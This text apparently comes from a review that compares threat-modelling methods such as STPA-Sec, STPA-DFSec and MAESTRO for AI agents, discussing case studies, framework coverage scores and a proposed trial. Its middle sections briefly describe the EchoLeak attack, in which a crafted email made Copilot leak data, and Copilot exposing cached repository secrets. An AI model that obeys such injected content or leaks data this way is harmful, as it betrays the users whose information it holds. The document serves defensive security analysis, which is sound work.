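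Yu and colleagues use the example of a system that lets a driver lock and unlock a car with a smartphone, through a cloud server and a controller in the car door. They aim to prevent three things: a failure to lock that nobody notices, a failure to lock or unlock that the driver does notice, and a leak of sensitive information. They assume that the parts have wireless connections, but not that these connections are secure.

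For the function that sends data, they find that the data may not arrive, may arrive late, or may pass through the hands of an attacker who reads or changes it. They then find four ways in which an attacker could make it late:

1. Changing the function's algorithm so that it takes longer.
2. Making the input larger.
3. Using up the computing resources that the function needs.
4. Adding equipment to the link that slows the data down.

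For late registration by the door controller, the STPA-Sec analysis finds tampering with the algorithm at either end and interference with the link, but not the lack of computing resources. Yu and colleagues matched the results of the two analyses and report that their method produced a counterpart to every scenario from the original method, as well as extra scenarios.

They go too far when they conclude that STPA-Sec "cannot" identify the occupied computing resources. A controller that responds late because something else is using its processor is an example of unsafe controller behaviour. Their own method has a heading for this cause, which made it easier to find. The same people did both analyses, which they admit may have influenced the results. They could have carried ideas from one to the other.

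The data-flow version also lost useful detail. In the STPA-Sec analysis, a driver might send the wrong command either because an attacker had altered the phone's screen to mislead the driver or because the phone showed the wrong state of the car. The data-flow analysis merged both into a single case of someone tricking a valid user into using incorrect data. Fixing the first problem requires protecting the app, while fixing the second requires checking the information from the car.

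Yu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the units each version analyzes. A control action, such as registering the door controller, involves several functions, such as processing, encrypting and sending data, and many control actions use the same functions. The data-flow version therefore shows which function has the problem, while the control version shows the situation in which it matters.

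Torkildson, Li and Johnsen had earlier also combined STPA-Sec with data-flow diagrams and found additional threats, but they made the data-flow diagram by turning the arrows of a control structure into data channels. Yu and colleagues object that this can still miss data that was never part of a control loop. For example, both the control structure and the data-flow diagram would omit a log of customers' messages that nobody uses to control the agent.

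### Tool calls that act and move data

Yu and colleagues recommend their method for systems whose main asset is data, and STPA-Sec for systems that mainly provide a service. Agents don't fit either description neatly. When the calendar agent emails Bob, the same call changes his plans and sends him information. Even reading can disclose information, because a web search sends the agent's question to another company's server.

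Researchers demonstrated an attack, known as EchoLeak, in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the malicious content. A control structure might show retrieving outside content as feedback, since information comes back to the agent, but the request itself can carry data out. The Agent Incident Registry deals with this ambiguity by counting an automatic request as an agent's action if it has a consequence and no person made the choice.

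For tool calls, treating the release of data as a control action is the best of the three replies. The analyst can keep one list of commands and add to each entry what data the call carries and who receives it. For example, "the agent searches the web for a clinic" becomes "the agent sends a search company the name of a customer and the customer's illness". This also suits enforcement, because the kind of checking software Doshi and colleagues propose already intercepts each call. The analyst still has to list disclosure as a loss, or there will be no reason to call the search unsafe.

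A threat map needs data flows to show information that moves without a tool call, such as logs, saved memories and temporary copies. In one registry record, Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories, along with working passwords or keys, from its cache. A control structure could easily include the agent, its user and the repository but omit the cache, because nobody gives the cache commands.

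A company probably doesn't need a full STPA-DFSec analysis for every small agent. It could begin by listing each place where data accumulates, what goes in and who can read it. A detailed data-flow diagram is also less informative for the model itself than for a car key, because encryption software uses its inputs in a fixed way, while anything in a language model's context might affect anything it writes. The most useful parts of the diagram are therefore those that show what enters the context and where the output can go.

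Membership inference and model stealing fit awkwardly into all of these approaches. They are mainly the supplier's problem if the shop rents its model, but a shop that trained the model on its own customers' records should add a loss for each attack and limit how much any one account can query the model.

Resource hijacking isn't a release of information, so the first two replies don't help. STPA-DFSec's heading for computing resources would cover it if the mining slowed the agent down. On a server with spare capacity, the agent would run normally and the only sign might be a larger bill. MAESTRO's layer 4 entry is the easiest reminder to set a spending alert.

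## What comparative studies show about coverage, effort and agreement

So far, the comparison between the two frames has relied mostly on worked examples, and whoever writes an example chooses the problems in it. A fairer test would have one group of analysts apply MAESTRO and another apply STPA to the same agent, then count what each group found. Nobody appears to have published such a trial. The nearest evidence comes from safety engineers who tried STPA and other methods on boats, and from security researchers who compared versions of STRIDE or scored published guidance against a list of threats.

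### Three methods on one boat

Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, analysed ReVolt, a three-metre scale model of a planned autonomous ship. At the time, people still operated it remotely. The researchers used three methods, in this order:

- **FMVEA** (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effect Analysis) goes through the components and considers how each could fail or how someone could misuse it. It uses STRIDE's six kinds of threat for the second part.
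- **STPA with STPA-Sec**, which they treated as a single method.
- **CHASSIS** (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) starts from the ways people use the system and works out how each use could go wrong.

They list the hours they spent on each task, which add up as follows:

| Method | Longest task | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Analysing each component's failures and threats (27 hours) | 55 |
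| STPA with STPA-Sec | Drawing the control structure (30 hours) | 105 |
| CHASSIS | Filling in the hazard table (20.5 hours) | 82.5 |

The STPA total includes 23 hours spent finding mitigations, a task that isn't on FMVEA's list. Without those hours, STPA still took about 50% longer than FMVEA. The researchers knew the boat better by the time they reached STPA, which should have made them faster, so STPA probably does take longer.

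The order is a bigger problem for the results on hazards, because people may notice more on a second or third look whatever method they use. With FMVEA, the researchers mostly found failures of single components, such as a lost connection. With STPA, they found more problems between components or people, such as setting a route when the dock hasn't given permission because other ships are leaving. With CHASSIS, they found problems in the sequence of operations, such as an operator giving commands before completing the safety procedures.

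Torkildson and colleagues conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but they give no counts. Readers therefore cannot work out how many hazards analysts found per hour with each method, or how many they found with only one method.

FMVEA resembles the part of MAESTRO in which an analyst goes through threats one layer at a time, but it has no equivalent of MAESTRO's search for cross-layer threats. The boat study is therefore stronger evidence for looking at interactions, which MAESTRO's users also try to do, than for choosing STPA over MAESTRO.

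The study also shows weaknesses in STPA that matter for agents. The researchers listed loss of information as a loss from the start, but they thought the method could still miss poorly encrypted stored data. They looked for unsafe commands by checking combinations of variables describing the boat's state, and encryption wasn't one of them.

The other weakness is that the version of STPA they used examines one command at a time, even though commands can depend on each other. In an emergency, for example, the boat may have to turn and slow down at the same time. They got around this by treating the speed command as a variable when they analysed the course command. An analyst could do the same for the calendar agent, whose update to a meeting is safe only if the right emails follow.

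### Adding a data-flow diagram

The following year, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019), in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, returned to the same boat to find out which threat-modelling technique would best fill STPA-Sec's gaps. They tried five and counted the threats that each one added:

| Technique added to STPA-Sec | What it describes | New threats |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | Where data moves and where the system stores it | 5 |
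| Misuse cases | How someone could abuse each use of the system | 2 |
| Attack tree | The different ways to reach an attacker's goal | 1 |
| Business process diagram | The steps in operating the system | 1 |
| Socio-technical model | The goals of people and systems, and how they depend on each other | 0 |

The data-flow diagram produced the most threats, but its five mostly concern missing encryption between different pairs of components. Someone else might count them as one weakness that occurs in several places. A count also doesn't measure how much threats differ in kind. The business process diagram produced only one threat, but it was quite different: a malicious operator could install a keylogger and steal information about the boat's movements and cargo.

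They also asked whether to do the security analysis before the safety analysis. They turned the control structure into a data-flow diagram and added connections that don't directly steer the boat, such as its 4G link. This gave them a longer list of communications that needed encryption, including commands from the remote controller and signals from sensors such as video cameras. They looked for unsafe control actions only after this.

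Torkildson, Li and Johnsen conclude that starting with security reveals more safety risks, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Although they argue that tampering with any of these communications could lead to an unsafe control action, they don't report how many unsafe control actions they found with each order. They had also already analysed the boat with safety first, so they began the second analysis with knowledge from the first.

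Still, their advice takes little work to follow. To convert a control structure to a data-flow diagram, the analyst mostly copies each element across and can then add whatever is missing. For an agent, this would put logs, caches and saved memories on the diagram before the analyst starts listing unsafe commands. STPA-DFSec goes further and replaces the control structure.

### Separate teams, and the problem they create

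When the same people use several methods, they can carry ideas from one to the next. Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* by working as two independent teams on the same autonomous ship concept. One team used an extended version of STPA, and the other used UFoI-E, which looks for uncontrolled flows of information and energy. They then compared how complete the analyses were relative to each other and how much effort each took.

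Using independent teams is an improvement, but with only one team per method, it is impossible to tell whether better results come from the method or the team. Carreras Guzman and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Both boat studies also end with recommendations to combine methods.

The advice to use both methods is sensible, but these study designs make it hard to reach any other conclusion. Two teams will nearly always find some different hazards, even if they use the same method, and each difference then looks like a reason to use both. The researchers would have needed at least two teams per method to see how much results vary between teams using the same one.

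### Single components or interacting pairs

Security researchers have run more controlled comparisons, but of methods that are much more alike. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested two ways of using STRIDE. In one, participants examined each component of a software system in isolation, and in the other, they examined pairs of interacting components. The study compared how well participants found threats, how long they took, how difficult they thought each technique was, and which they preferred.

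These experiments left some questions about performance open, and a later replication compared the same two variants of STRIDE on productivity (how many correct threats people find in a given time) and precision (what share of the reported threats are correct). By then, companies were doing more threat analysis but had little evidence for choosing one technique over another. If two versions of STRIDE are this hard to compare, a handful of case studies is unlikely to show whether MAESTRO or STPA performs better.

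Comparing single components with pairs is only partly like comparing layers with control structures. Examining components in isolation is like going through MAESTRO's layers one at a time, while examining pairs is like the cross-layer search or following a single arrow in a control structure. Neither variant requires following a whole loop, so people using either could miss one like the expense agent's.

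Both variants also use STRIDE's six kinds of threat, so neither has a step for considering when withholding a command would be dangerous. If pairs clearly did better, that would support MAESTRO's cross-layer search but provide little evidence about STPA.

The experiment is more useful as a model for a trial. Since the kinds of threat were the same in both variants, any difference in the results would come mainly from how people divided up the system. MAESTRO and STPA also differ in their diagrams, starting points and vocabularies, and only MAESTRO comes with its own list of threats. A trial comparing them would have to give both groups the same list, or it would partly be testing the list.

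### Scores for frameworks

The evidence about agents is less direct. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* reports that isolating the agent's memory, checking its plans and watching for unusual behaviour sped up detection in NetMoniAI. This shows that defences chosen with MAESTRO's help can work, but not that the layers were necessary, because an engineer might well have isolated the memory without MAESTRO.

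*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) contains a much broader comparison. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats to systems with several agents. After an expert's review, they organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories. They scored 16 published frameworks on every item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific defence. A framework counts as covering an item if it scores 2 or 3.

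MAESTRO has no entry of its own among the 16, but it contributes to two. It is part of the entry for OWASP's work on agents, which combines five documents and has the highest coverage, at 65.3%. It is also the method behind an entry on securing Google's A2A protocol, which has one of the lowest results, scoring above the minimum on only 28 items, or 14.5%. The two results differ because the scores depend on how much advice the documents contain and what they set out to cover. STPA isn't among the 16 and would probably score badly, since it gives analysts a way to look for problems but no ready-made defences.

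#### How 65.3% fits with "no majority"

The abstract gives OWASP's overall coverage as 65.3% but also states that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. These claims can't both be true if they use the same definition of coverage, because the overall figure is an average of the nine categories, weighted by size. If OWASP covered at most half of every category, it would cover at most half of the total.

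The category scores confirm that the second statement is wrong. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 items about identity and provenance, for a total of 41 points. Every item scores at least 1, which accounts for 19 points. The other 22 come from items that scored 2 or 3, each of which adds at most 2 more points. OWASP therefore covers at least 11 of the 19 items, or 58%.

The abstract probably misreports a different result. A chart caption states that no category reaches an average score of 1.6 across the 16 frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues take an average of 1.6 to mean that most frameworks give meaningful guidance on a category. The caption is therefore about how many frameworks cover a category, while the abstract is about how much of a category one framework covers.

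Even so, OWASP gives a direct and specific defence for only 14.5% of the items. It gives moderate or indirect guidance for the other 50.8% included in the 65.3% total.

The choice of items also affects the ranking. There are 34 items on non-determinism (a model behaving differently from one run to the next) but only seven on injection, so non-determinism counts nearly five times as much towards the total. One of the five items that no framework covers is a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no framework could reasonably address by name. The description of the scoring includes no measure of agreement between scorers, although it must often be hard to decide whether guidance is "indirect" or "minimal".

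These scores can help a company decide which documents to read. They are weak evidence of what an analyst would find with each method, because an analyst with excellent guidance on memory poisoning may still not notice that a particular agent has a memory.

### Would two analysts find the same things?

Torkildson and colleagues expected STPA and FMVEA to give more consistent results than CHASSIS, which relies more on expert judgement. This is plausible, but no second team repeated any of their analyses.

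The recorded disagreements among MAESTRO users are mostly about which layer a threat belongs in. Different users put prompt injection in different layers, but they all found it. Two analysts could disagree about every layer and still produce equally good lists of threats. They could also agree perfectly because both had missed the same threat, so agreement is worth measuring only alongside accuracy.

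In the war game with surveillance drones, the two teams agreed much more on losses and hazards than on specific attacks. This suggests that analysts using STPA may agree well in its early steps and much less when they write scenarios. However, the teams had different goals and different knowledge of the system, so some of that gap was not due to the method.

### Using language models to cut the cost

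A company with dozens of small agents can't spend 105 hours analysing each one. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free, open-source software that uses language models to help fill in an analysis, keep it organised and trace the links between its parts. The paper reports that language models could complete these tasks with high accuracy when tested on real STPA analyses by engineers and researchers.

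Existing analyses are a convenient way to test a model, but if the score depends on matching what the engineers wrote, the model gets no credit for finding a real hazard they overlooked. Finding such hazards would be one of the best reasons to use it.

Generating hazards costs almost nothing. Hong and colleagues paid less than $2 for a list of 1,159. But at two minutes per hazard, a person would need almost 39 hours to read the list, longer than Torkildson's team needed to draw the boat's control structure. Language models save the most time when they help people discard weak entries as well as write new ones.

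Drawing the control structure may be harder to hand over to a model. A model can read the code and design documents, but these may not mention that the person who receives the agent's alerts is on holiday or has no authority to stop the agent, so somebody still has to ask.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) deals with the reliability of such tools by applying STPA to the tool itself. Besides unlogged calls and reports sent too early, the hazards include:

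- Two parts of one analysis come from different versions of the model, and nobody notices.
- The written principles that guide the tool change between runs.
- Someone tampers with the description of the system and so steers the analysis.

The first two hazards affect agreement directly. Suppose a company repeats an analysis after six months and finds ten new hazards. If nobody recorded which version of the model did each analysis, the company can't tell whether its agent has become more dangerous or the model has become better at finding hazards. The third hazard lets an attacker hide a risky tool from the people assessing it.

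The tool also includes a voting component. Voting among several answers can remove occasional mistakes, but answers from the same model may all contain the same mistake. Good logs make such a mistake easier to trace, but only after someone has noticed it.

### A trial that could decide the matter

The trial proposed here is new, and its numbers are suggestions. It would use one agent that is small but has all the important parts, such as a refund agent with a human approver, a long-term memory, an outside payment tool and a monitoring system. All the analysts would get the same description of the agent and the same threat catalogue, OWASP's taxonomy of 17 threats. The organisers would assign them at random to four groups:

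- The catalogue alone
- The catalogue and MAESTRO
- The catalogue and STPA
- The catalogue and both methods

The first group is important because a good catalogue and some common sense might be enough to find most of the problems. The last group should get no more time than the others, or it could do better just by working longer.

The organisers would build 40 flaws into the agent and run it in a test environment to confirm that each can cause harm. Ten would involve feedback loops, ten unsafe actions, ten information leaks, and ten weaknesses in a single component. At least half should be able to cause harm without an attacker. Supporters of both methods should agree on the list before the trial, because a list with 30 feedback-loop flaws would favour STPA and one with 30 information leaks would favour MAESTRO.

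In their reports, analysts would describe each problem in plain words, naming the component, what goes wrong and who suffers. They would leave out layer numbers and STPA terms so that the two people scoring each report couldn't easily tell which method the analyst had used.

| Score | What the scorers would record |
|---|---|
| Loops | Whether the analyst follows the effect all the way back to the decision it influences |
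| Unsafe actions | Whether the analyst names the command, the context and the harm, with separate totals for commands given, withheld, mistimed or of the wrong duration |
| Time | Hours of training and hours of analysis, kept separate |
| Agreement | The share of findings that two analysts with the same method have in common |

For example, if two analysts each report 20 problems and 15 are the same, they have reported 25 different problems in total, and their agreement is 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. The organisers should calculate agreement separately for hazards and for causes, since the war game suggests that the two figures may differ a lot.

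The scorers would also total the leaks and single-component weaknesses, which MAESTRO is probably good at finding. They would need to count false alarms too, because an analyst could find all 40 flaws by reporting every problem imaginable. If an analyst reports a problem that the organisers didn't build in, they should test it on the running agent and give credit if it is real.

Torkildson's team spent 42 hours on losses, hazards and the control structure before listing any unsafe control actions. A short deadline could make STPA look useless when it is only slow to start. The organisers could collect findings after 4, 8 and 16 hours to see whether one method overtakes another. The agent has to be simple enough for people to finish within 16 hours.

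Each analyst should work alone, because a team of four produces only one result. If the better method raises the number of flaws found by one standard deviation, which is a large effect, a two-group comparison would need about 17 analysts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study with four groups would therefore need about 68 analysts. An effect half as large would need about 64 per group, and few organisers could recruit that many.

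Before asking 68 analysts to spend two days each, the organisers could run a pilot in which a language model follows each method's instructions on the same agent many times. They would have to keep the model's version and the instructions fixed. The results might not carry over to people, who can get bored halfway through a long table, but they would show whether the flaws were too easy or too hard to find.

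The most useful comparison for a company would be between the group using both methods and the better of the two groups using only one. If these groups find the same number of flaws in the same time, the company can choose one method and learn to use it well.
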